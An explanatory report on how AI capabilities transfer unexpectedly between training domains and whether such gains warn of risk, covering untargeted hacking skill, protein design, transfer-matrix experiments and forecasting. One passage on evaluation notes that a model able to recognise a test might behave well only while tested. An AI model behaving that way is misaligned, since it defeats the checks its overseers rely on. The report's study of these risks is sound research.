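# Unexpected capability generalisation across training domains as an early warning signal for AI risk

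## What it means for a capability to spread beyond its training domain

AI models sometimes become good at things their developers did not train them to do. For instance, a company might train a model to write software and find that it can also break into software. Researchers disagree about whether such gains are early warnings of danger, and whether they should trigger extra testing, stronger safeguards or delay. In this debate, a capability is something a model can do reliably when it has suitable prompts, tools and time. A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter and methods, such as mathematics, coding or biology. Transfer is a gain or loss of capability in one domain caused by training in another.

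In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at attacking software. When asked, it could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. They attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and added that the same improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners.

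In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, proteins based on the designs of one model, GPT-6.2, showed evidence of binding to five target molecules in the laboratory. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 candidates, about 11%, showed such evidence. In that experiment GPT-6.2 supplied the three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models proposed the chemical sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* describes a test by the researcher Xinming Tu, who found that Anthropic's latest general-purpose models predicted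 the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did.

### How a model acquires its skills

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text and other data. Nobody chooses which individual skills it should learn at this stage, but some grasp of programming helps it predict the next line of a program, and some grasp of proof helps it predict the next step of a proof. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people were surprised that such a simple task produced grammar, working code and factual recall.

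Developers then steer the model with further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Coding suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run each program and check the result. But the training adjusts the same numerical weights that the model uses for everything else, so practice at tracing a bug may also change how the model reads a network protocol or plans a long piece of work.

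The phrase "beyond its training domain" needs careful definition because models like Mythos Preview are trained on some material from nearly every domain. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the training data included public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A crawl of the public internet almost certainly includes security manuals, bug reports, published exploits and a lot of biology. An untargeted capability is therefore one that the developer did not deliberately train for, even if the training data included material about it.

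Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving the word "generalisation" for success on tasks that differ qualitatively from a system's earlier experience or training. They point out that outsiders can rarely tell whether a language model has generalised in this sense, because outsiders typically do not know what was in the training data, and the model may be recalling similar examples.

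Developers measure capabilities largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on elicitation, the work testers do with prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what the model can do. When Anthropic ran automated tests of biological and chemical risk on Mythos Preview, it gave the model tools, studied where it failed and rewrote the prompts. Anthropic also tested a version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide a skill, and reported the highest score from any version.

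A skill can look new when earlier tests failed to bring it out. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to write out its intermediate steps could significantly improve its performance. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, cite this as a case of "capability overhang", where a model has an ability that the research community has not noticed. When a model seems to have a skill that its predecessor lacked, part of the difference may come from how the two were tested.

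### Untargeted and unexpected gains

People tend to call a gain like Mythos Preview's "surprising", which conflates two claims. One is that the capability was untargeted, meaning that the developer did not aim for it in training. The other is that it was unexpected, meaning that earlier forecasts did not predict it. A developer can get a skill that it did not aim for but outsiders predicted, or pursue a skill for years and get far more of it than anyone forecast.

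| | Forecasters predicted it | Forecasters missed it, or missed its size |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers trained for it** | The 2025 scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| **Developers did not train for it** | Hacking skill as a side effect of training in coding and web browsing | The size of Mythos Preview's gain in writing exploits |

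The leading developers have long deliberately targeted mathematics, and forecasters had made predictions for both mathematics examples. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts with the results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. By contrast, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) had given the olympiad gold-medal result a probability of only 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

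Those olympiad forecasts came from a tournament held in 2022, and by the summer of 2025 the same result looked much less remarkable. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. Someone who had followed the benchmarks until then had little reason for surprise, so a claim that a result was unexpected should always specify who was forecasting and when.

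Some people expected that training a model on other tasks could also make it better at hacking. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose training environments teach a model to code and browse the web autonomously, and also make it "a good hacker". A year later, Anthropic gave much the same account of a real model.

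The size of the gains was harder to foresee. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the one clear miss was Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low. Mythos Preview later produced 181 working exploits on a test where its predecessor had produced two. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up, but in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. A forecaster using the latest trend would therefore have been less surprised than one using an older trend.

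GPT-6's ability to design proteins is hard to classify. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*, a Japanese news item, relays the point that OpenAI has not disclosed its biology training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the skill was deliberately trained. It also reports that the skill grew with each generation of models, which would mean it developed gradually even if it surprised the public.

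Capability gains are more worrying when they are both untargeted and unexpected, because the developer may have neither tests nor safeguards ready for them. A developer can prepare for an untargeted gain that it expects. For example, if it knows that hacking skill tends to improve with coding skill, it can schedule hacking tests for every new coding model. If a targeted skill improves more than forecast, the developer needs to review its forecasting method, but it was at least monitoring the right domain.

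### Three meanings of "emergence"

Much of the research on these gains uses the term "emergence", which authors use to mean different things. Krakauer and colleagues, writing from complexity science (the study of systems with many interacting parts), distinguish three kinds of claim about language models.

Some abilities appear to improve suddenly as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later found that some of these jumps become smooth improvements when success is measured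 on a more continuous scale, though other researchers doubt that this holds in general.

Other authors call an ability emergent if a model has it without being explicitly trained for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. Their examples include reasoning by analogy and legal analysis.

The remaining claim is that networks form internal world models, simplified representations of a subject, while learning only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the best-known case, researchers trained OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues find this kind of evidence the most provocative, but they also cite a rival analysis, according to which the supposed board model was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

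None of the three satisfies them. In physics, emergence means that a simpler description becomes sufficient. An engineer, for example, can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking each molecule. By that standard, a high benchmark score is not enough to show emergence; researchers would also have to find simplified variables inside the network that explain its performance. Krakauer and colleagues also object that claims about sudden or untrained skills rest on the unproven assumptions that the skills are new and general, that simpler models lack them, and that nobody could have predicted them from the training data and the size of the model.

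The debate about early warnings mainly concerns skills that developers did not train for. Sudden improvement affects whether forecasters can predict a gain, and internal world models may help explain why training in one domain improves performance in another. The stricter definition from physics is reasonable as scientific vocabulary but matters less for safety. A working exploit gives an attacker access to a computer whether the network behind it has reorganised itself or combined fragments of published attacks. Memorisation matters more for predicting later capabilities, because a skill that rests on remembered examples should weaken on problems unlike them and gives less reason to expect further surprises in other domains.

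### What an early warning must do

A gain in capability works as an early warning only if someone who can respond is able to observe it early enough to act before the harm occurs. These conditions are hard to meet together. Tests on a finished model give fairly firm evidence, but only after the developer has spent the money and made plans for release. Hints from a small experimental model come sooner but are easier to misread, and a developer that reacts to all of them will face many false alarms.

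Mythos Preview gives some idea of the timescale. Anthropic saw early signs of very strong general capabilities during training and began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. During those weeks, it could still decide who would get the model. However, Anthropic admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

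An influential version of the warning-system idea dates from May 2023. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) introduced it for Google DeepMind, and Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, set it out in full. They observed that frontier AI models often show capabilities their developers did not foresee, so a developer could produce a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without trying to. They proposed testing what harm a model is capable of and, separately, whether it is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

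Testing would begin before a large training run. Developers would test weaker models, including earlier ones and experimental ones built in preparation, to forecast how the planned model would score. They could repeat the tests at intervals during the run. Outside researchers and auditors would join the testing before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards because users find applications that no tester thought of. If the results were worrying, the developer could study the cause, change the training method or train a smaller model instead. Sufficiently worrying results would justify delaying or pausing the run. Shevlane and colleagues also advised developers not to make firm promises about release dates, since these would leave less time to respond to a warning.

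Shevlane calls evaluation "not a panacea", and he and his co-authors expected it to miss some risks. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so testing weaker models would not reveal them. Testers may fail to bring out a hidden skill or to foresee how it could do harm, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

In the 2023 proposal, the warning is a measured dangerous capability or harmful inclination, and the unpredictability of new skills is mostly a reason to look for such warnings. Treating an unexpected gain as a warning in itself extends this idea. If a model turns out to be good at designing proteins, and its developer neither aimed at that skill nor predicted it, other skills may also have grown unnoticed, including harmful ones, even though the model has not failed a safety test. The strength of this inference depends on how closely skills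 in different domains rise and fall together, which researchers can measure by training models on one domain and testing them on others.

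## Measuring transfer by training on one domain and testing on others

The basic experiment starts with one model, usually one fresh from pretraining. Researchers train a separate copy on each domain, using the same number of problems and the same settings, then test every copy on every domain. Since the copies began identical, any difference between them comes from the training data or from random variation between runs. A released commercial model cannot provide this evidence, because its developer has usually trained it on many domains together.

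The results go into a transfer matrix with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The entry in row i and column j is S(i, j) − B(j), where S(i, j) is the score on domain j of the copy trained on domain i, and B(j) is the original model's score on domain j. Diagonal entries show how much training on a domain improves the model's score on that same domain. The other entries show transfer, and a negative one means that training on one domain made the model worse at another.

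In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, on one domain each and tested every copy on all four domains. The domains were mathematics, science, logic (riddles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie) and mixed puzzles. Each copy received 5,000 problems and was trained by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each problem. The table gives the change in accuracy from the first training step to the last, in percentage points.

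| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| **Science** | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| **Logic** | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| **Puzzles** | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points, while only puzzle training raised the puzzle score much. Transfer was also asymmetric, as logic training added 24.2 points in mathematics but mathematics training added only 9.0 in logic.

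Some of this improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The science test, GPQA, offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The copies began at 8% to 11%, which suggests the model often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Mathematics training raised the science score to 19.6%, still below guessing. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in *REASONING GYM*. Rewards jumped at the start of their runs partly because the model was learning the required answer format.

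### Which domains gain and which lose

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran the experiment on six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. For each domain, they trained a copy of each of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. They also trained one copy of each model on all 18,000 problems. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training on other domains, but performance in logic, simulation and tables barely improved without training on the same domain. The copies trained on all six domains did about as well in each domain as the copies trained only on that domain, and sometimes better.

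Even in the receptive domains, outside training helped mostly with easy problems. Scores rose much more on simple programming exercises than on competition-level ones. For each run, the researchers kept the version with the best average across all tests. This favours versions that transfer well, so the real effect of outside training may be somewhat weaker than it appears in their matrix.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected the results. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues restricted the mathematics training to harder problems, the score on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%. But the score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

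Reasoning Gym, a library by Stojanovski and colleagues, contains more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. After training on games, the model's score on a game held out from training rose only from 0% to 3.3%, but its algebra score rose by 21.8 points. A developer that tested the model only on games would have seen almost no progress and missed the large gain in algebra, although part of that gain may again be due to answer format.

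Most of the matrices show some losses. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, tested six categories of visual problem. Training on geometry raised the geometry score by 6.6 points, but cut the puzzle score from 7.5 to 4.1 and lowered the algorithmic score by 1.1 points. They suggest that the geometry problems reward reading a single number off a picture, whereas the algorithmic ones require the model to simulate a process step by step, so a habit that works in one domain causes mistakes in the other. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

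Meng and colleagues also found that logic training added 11.0 points in their "cognition" category (mental rotation and pattern completion), while cognition training added only 5.8 in logic. They interpret this as evidence that some skills are prerequisites for others. The cognition test may also be easy to improve on, since training on any of the six categories raised scores by at least 4.6 points. A ten-point gain on one test need not represent as much learning as a ten-point gain on another, so an asymmetry may reflect differences between the tests as well as the skills.

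Transfer is stronger between domains with similar structure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports a transfer matrix for six negotiation settings, and the two largest transfers were between the two settings that involved haggling over a price, at 0.317 in one direction and 0.184 in the other. Training on scheduling meetings made the model considerably worse at one of the price negotiations and at negotiating a job offer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a Meta study of agents that act over many steps, found that transfer was wider when the training environment gave the model more information to process and required more planning.

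Adding up rows in a matrix of single-domain runs does not predict what happens when a developer trains a model on several domains, in turn or together. Yang and colleagues found that copies trained on one domain alone scored 82.8% in mathematics and 38.3% in science in their final tests. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% and 40.8%. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, so the later mathematics training erased much of what the model had learned about science. With three domains, the average score ranged from 56.3% for the worst order to 70.0% for the best, and mixing all the problems together gave 71.9%.

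### Reducing transfer to one number

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, wanted to compare models that had improved in mathematics by different amounts. They proposed a Transferability Index, which takes two steps to calculate:

Relative gain on a benchmark = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

Transferability Index of a group = 100 × (average relative gain across the group's benchmarks) ÷ (average relative gain across the mathematics benchmarks)

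One index measures transfer to other reasoning tasks, such as coding, science and planning. A second measures transfer to tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. An index of 50 means that performance on that group improved half as much, in relative terms, as performance on mathematics, and a negative index means that it got worse.

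Among more than 20 open models, those trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. But these models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with each method. The supervised fine-tuning copy learned from correct worked solutions generated by a larger Qwen model, while the reinforcement learning copy received a reward when its own final answer was right.

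Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8%, and supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions raised it to 49.8%. On the tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 21.1%. The indices for that group of tasks were +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for supervised fine-tuning.

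The index can mislead when the gain in the trained domain is small. A third copy, trained to imitate short solutions without extended reasoning, improved in mathematics only from 27.7% to 32.3%. Its index for other reasoning tasks was +741.5, more than nine times that of the copy trained with reinforcement learning (+79.6). The index was so high because the small gain in mathematics made the denominator tiny, and almost all of the numerator came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The copy had not become a better all-round reasoner, and its coding score fell. The index is best read alongside the raw scores.

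Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has an advantage because it disturbs the model less. They measured how far the model's internal representations moved during training and found smaller shifts with reinforcement learning. But the evidence is mixed. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for fine-tuning on long solutions, yet the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved while the fine-tuned copy lost more than half its score.

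Alternatively, the origin of the solutions may matter more than the training method. In this comparison, the fine-tuned copy imitated another model, whereas the copy trained with reinforcement learning learned from its own attempts. In *ROSS* (2026), supervised training on a model's own answers to mathematics problems raised its scores on every coding and instruction-following benchmark tested. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore transfer too, at least when the model already writes good solutions. Knowing who wrote the training examples may help predict whether fine-tuning will have side effects in other domains.

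### A worked example: predicting what a terminal will print

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports transfer from a single training domain. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model on data from computer terminals, where a user types commands and the computer prints a reply. The model was trained to predict what the terminal would print, given the earlier exchange and the next command, rather than to carry out tasks. Another AI model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100.

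The team then tested the model's predictions in three domains missing from this round of training: software engineering tools, web search and calls to external tools such as databases. The predictions improved in all three.

| Test domain | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Gain ÷ terminal gain | Relative gain ÷ terminal relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
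| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The fifth column divides each gain by the gain in the trained domain. For every point gained on terminals, the model gained about four-fifths of a point in software engineering and search and about a third of a point in tool calls. The last column does the same with relative gains, as in the Transferability Index. By that measure, search improved more than terminals because it started from a lower score, and software engineering improved about half as much as terminals. A claim that "80% of the gain transferred" therefore depends on how the gain is measured.

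The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned general lessons about how computer systems respond to actions and how errors spread. But the gains outside the trained domain appeared within the first 10 of about 100 training steps, and the starting model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning which predictions the judge scores highly, which would help in all four domains.

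In another run, however, training the same starting model on prediction improved its performance on real tasks without any further training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done through a terminal, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also gained 9.0 points on a test of calling software functions, although the prediction training included no data of that kind. A developer that sets out to build a simulator may therefore end up with a more capable agent.

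### The same training data, two base models

Results like these suggest that a developer could measure a transfer ratio once and reuse it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give a strong reason for doubt. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using the same reinforcement learning method and the same number of steps. One was Qwen3-14B-Base and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, eight moved in opposite directions, though a few of those changes were under one point. Some of the larger ones were:

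| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |

The Qwen model had only been pretrained, while Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions. Gemma also learned much less mathematics during the experiment, so it had less to transfer. The experiment cannot show whether the model family, the earlier training or the small gain in mathematics caused the difference in results, but any of the three would prevent a ratio measured on one model from applying to another.

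Results differ even when the experiment is repeated on the same model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, as Huan and colleagues had, on problems from the same collection. Scores for following instructions and recognising made-up facts rose by 0.8 and 5.0 points in the earlier experiment, but fell by 6.6 and 6.7 points in the later one. The two groups' training settings and scoring were not identical, and such details can apparently determine whether a skill outside the training domain improves or declines.

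### Why skills transfer

One explanation for transfer is that domains share sub-skills. For example, checking calculations, tracking changing quantities and breaking problems into parts are useful in both mathematics and programming. If so, gains should be largest between domains that need the same sub-skills, as with the two price negotiations, and performance should fall where a learned habit is wrong for the new task.

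Cheng, Huang and colleagues model a version of this idea mathematically. In their model, a solver first picks a strategy, such as searching every case or simplifying the equation, and then carries it out. Suppose training changes the probability of choosing strategy z on a training problem by a factor r(z). On a new problem, the probability of choosing z after training is proportional to p(z) × r(z)^c, where p(z) is the probability before training and c measures how similar the two problems look to the solver. With many training problems, the factors multiply.

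The formula shows why similarity alone cannot predict whether transfer helps. A large c means only that the change in preferences carries over. If the new problem needs a strategy that training has made less likely, the score falls. Two models with different starting preferences p(z) can also respond differently to the same data. The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, but the strategies Qwen used shifted in roughly this way. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training.

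A model that has learned the sub-skills for a task often still can't combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve individual algebra problems but had never seen a worked example that chained several together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems produced no improvement. After the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, the same training produced large gains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practising skills one at a time gave little or no gain on tasks that required switching between them. However, an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach new combinations, so the dispute is about when it can do so.

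A different explanation is that a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics may need only a little further training, in almost any domain, to become better at it. If so, the test domain should matter more than the training domain, and some columns of the matrix should have high values in every row. Yang and colleagues' matrix has that pattern for mathematics, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues offer the same explanation for their results in mathematics, code and science. Neither group could check it directly, because neither controlled the Qwen models' pretraining data.

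Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what their models saw in pretraining. They pretrained tiny models (100 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic stories and varied how often the same arithmetic appeared in a second setting, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 steps in that setting, even though it had seen only the simplest ones there in pretraining. This suggests that reinforcement learning needed some pretraining exposure to the second setting to work there. It does not show that training in one setting alone would improve the other, because half of the reinforcement learning problems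 also used the second setting.

The remaining explanation is that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, by making rare successes common. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only brings out existing ability, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays about the same, because the untrained model would also have succeeded eventually. Gains should also come quickly and depend little on what the training teaches. In support of this, Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite findings that even random or incorrect rewards can improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models, though such rewards help other model families much less.

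The pass@k results are mixed. In the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 15.7% to 33.5%, but its pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, a planning task that the untrained model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning extended what their models could solve only when the training problems were slightly too hard for them. Training on problems that pretraining had covered well only made their answers more reliable.

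Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these accounts apply to different starting points. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, training should make them more frequent. If it has every sub-skill but almost never produces a complete solution, it has to learn to combine the sub-skills, and pass@k should rise if it succeeds. If it lacks a sub-skill, reinforcement learning will probably fail until other training supplies it. Qu proposes measuring both the model's sub-skills and how often it produces complete solutions before training begins. In tests on three small models, some that performed every sub-skill reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded.

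If training only brings out an ability the model already has, testers can in principle detect it beforehand by letting the model try a dangerous task thousands of times and looking for occasional successes. A new combination of skills is harder to detect early, because the model may pass tests of every part and still fail the whole task until training teaches it to combine them. Developers therefore have reason to test the parts as well as the complete task.

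### From small open models to the largest ones

Most of these experiments used models with 3 billion to 35 billion parameters, and most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. That makes it hard to tell whether the results reflect transfer in general or Qwen's pretraining. The model family can matter even at the same size. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on their mathematics tasks, scores on a standard mathematics benchmark rose by 9.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 points for Meta's Llama.

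Some evidence suggests that the broad pattern holds across model sizes. Cheng, Hao and colleagues got very similar matrices from their models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. How the models improved was less consistent. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version after 64 attempts per problem, but the untrained 32-billion-parameter model never did within the range tested. Reinforcement learning may therefore add more new capabilities to a larger model.

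Other effects are smaller in larger models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that the full programme of prediction training across seven domains raised the average score by 8.7 points for a model with 35 billion parameters and by 4.0 points for one with 397 billion. The larger model started from a higher score and had less to gain. Learning an answer format also probably inflates several of the results from small models. The strongest commercial models should gain little from this because they have already had extensive training in following instructions.

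The pretraining explanation suggests the opposite. The largest models are pretrained on more text about nearly every subject, including security and biology, so almost any further training might bring out skills in those fields. Their developers also train for far longer than the few hundred steps typical of these experiments. These influences have opposing effects, and the small experiments do not show which is stronger.

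The matrices described here also omit the transfers that matter most for safety, since none includes hacking or protein design. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, in which better coding and reasoning brought better hacking, is a claim about a few cells of such a matrix. A developer could measure those transfers by running the experiment on smaller versions of its own models, which would share the large model's design and much of its training data. It would still have to judge how the results change with scale, since transfer that is near zero in a small model may not be near zero in a larger one.

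## Forecasting when a capability will appear

A capability gain is unexpected only relative to a forecast. Some forecasts come from surveys in which people predict benchmark scores, and others from trend lines across released models. Developers can also train small models and extrapolate their results to a larger one, or watch a training run for signs that a skill is about to form.

People have tended to forecast too little progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament, who gave such low odds for an olympiad gold medal, also underestimated future scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

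Extrapolation from small models starts from a more regular quantity. A model's average error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Forecasters then assume that the score on a particular task follows this error. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical formula:

Task score = a × exp(c × x) + b

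Here x is the prediction error on held-out text, and forecasters choose a, b and c to fit the small models' results. Lourie and his co-authors re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that only 18 (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate.

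Details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one project but went up and down in another that offered fewer answer options. On a different test, the trend was invisible because the models' prediction errors were too similar. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers measure performance, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may reduce it. For now, a forecaster has to check that a task scales predictably before relying on the curve.

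### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the dispute over sudden jumps by collecting dozens of tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance with the same kind of architecture and training objective. A forecaster extrapolating from GPT-3 would have predicted that PaLM would fail too.

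The size at which a skill appeared also varied between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens (words or fragments of words) and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p^L. For ten-token answers, this gives:

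| Per-token accuracy | Average number of correct tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 adds two correct tokens, on average, to a ten-token answer, but makes a fully correct answer about 12 times as likely. A small test can also miss early progress. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in 1,000 fully correct, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

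GPT-3's arithmetic fitted this account. When Schaeffer and his co-authors counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice marking.

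Critics have two main objections. The first is that scoring an answer by how many of its tokens are wrong can make a bad answer look good. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. The second objection is that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice tests, and this continuous measure still improved sharply once the models' prediction error fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that a continuous score removed the jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results, so the effect of the metric seems to depend on the task and the model. Schaeffer and colleagues also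 say that they do not rule out real emergent abilities.

A jump in a capability score can matter in practice even when the choice of metric explains it, because an exploit usually works or fails as a whole. If an attack needs ten correct steps, raising the reliability of each step from 0.70 to 0.95 turns an attack that rarely works into one that usually does. If the metric explains the jump, a forecaster might see it coming by tracking the individual steps. But that requires knowing what the correct steps are, which is easy for a sum with one right answer and much harder for an exploit that can be written in many ways.

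Finer measurements also do not necessarily reveal when a capability will appear. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six tasks, that models' predictions of the correct answer improved while their scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

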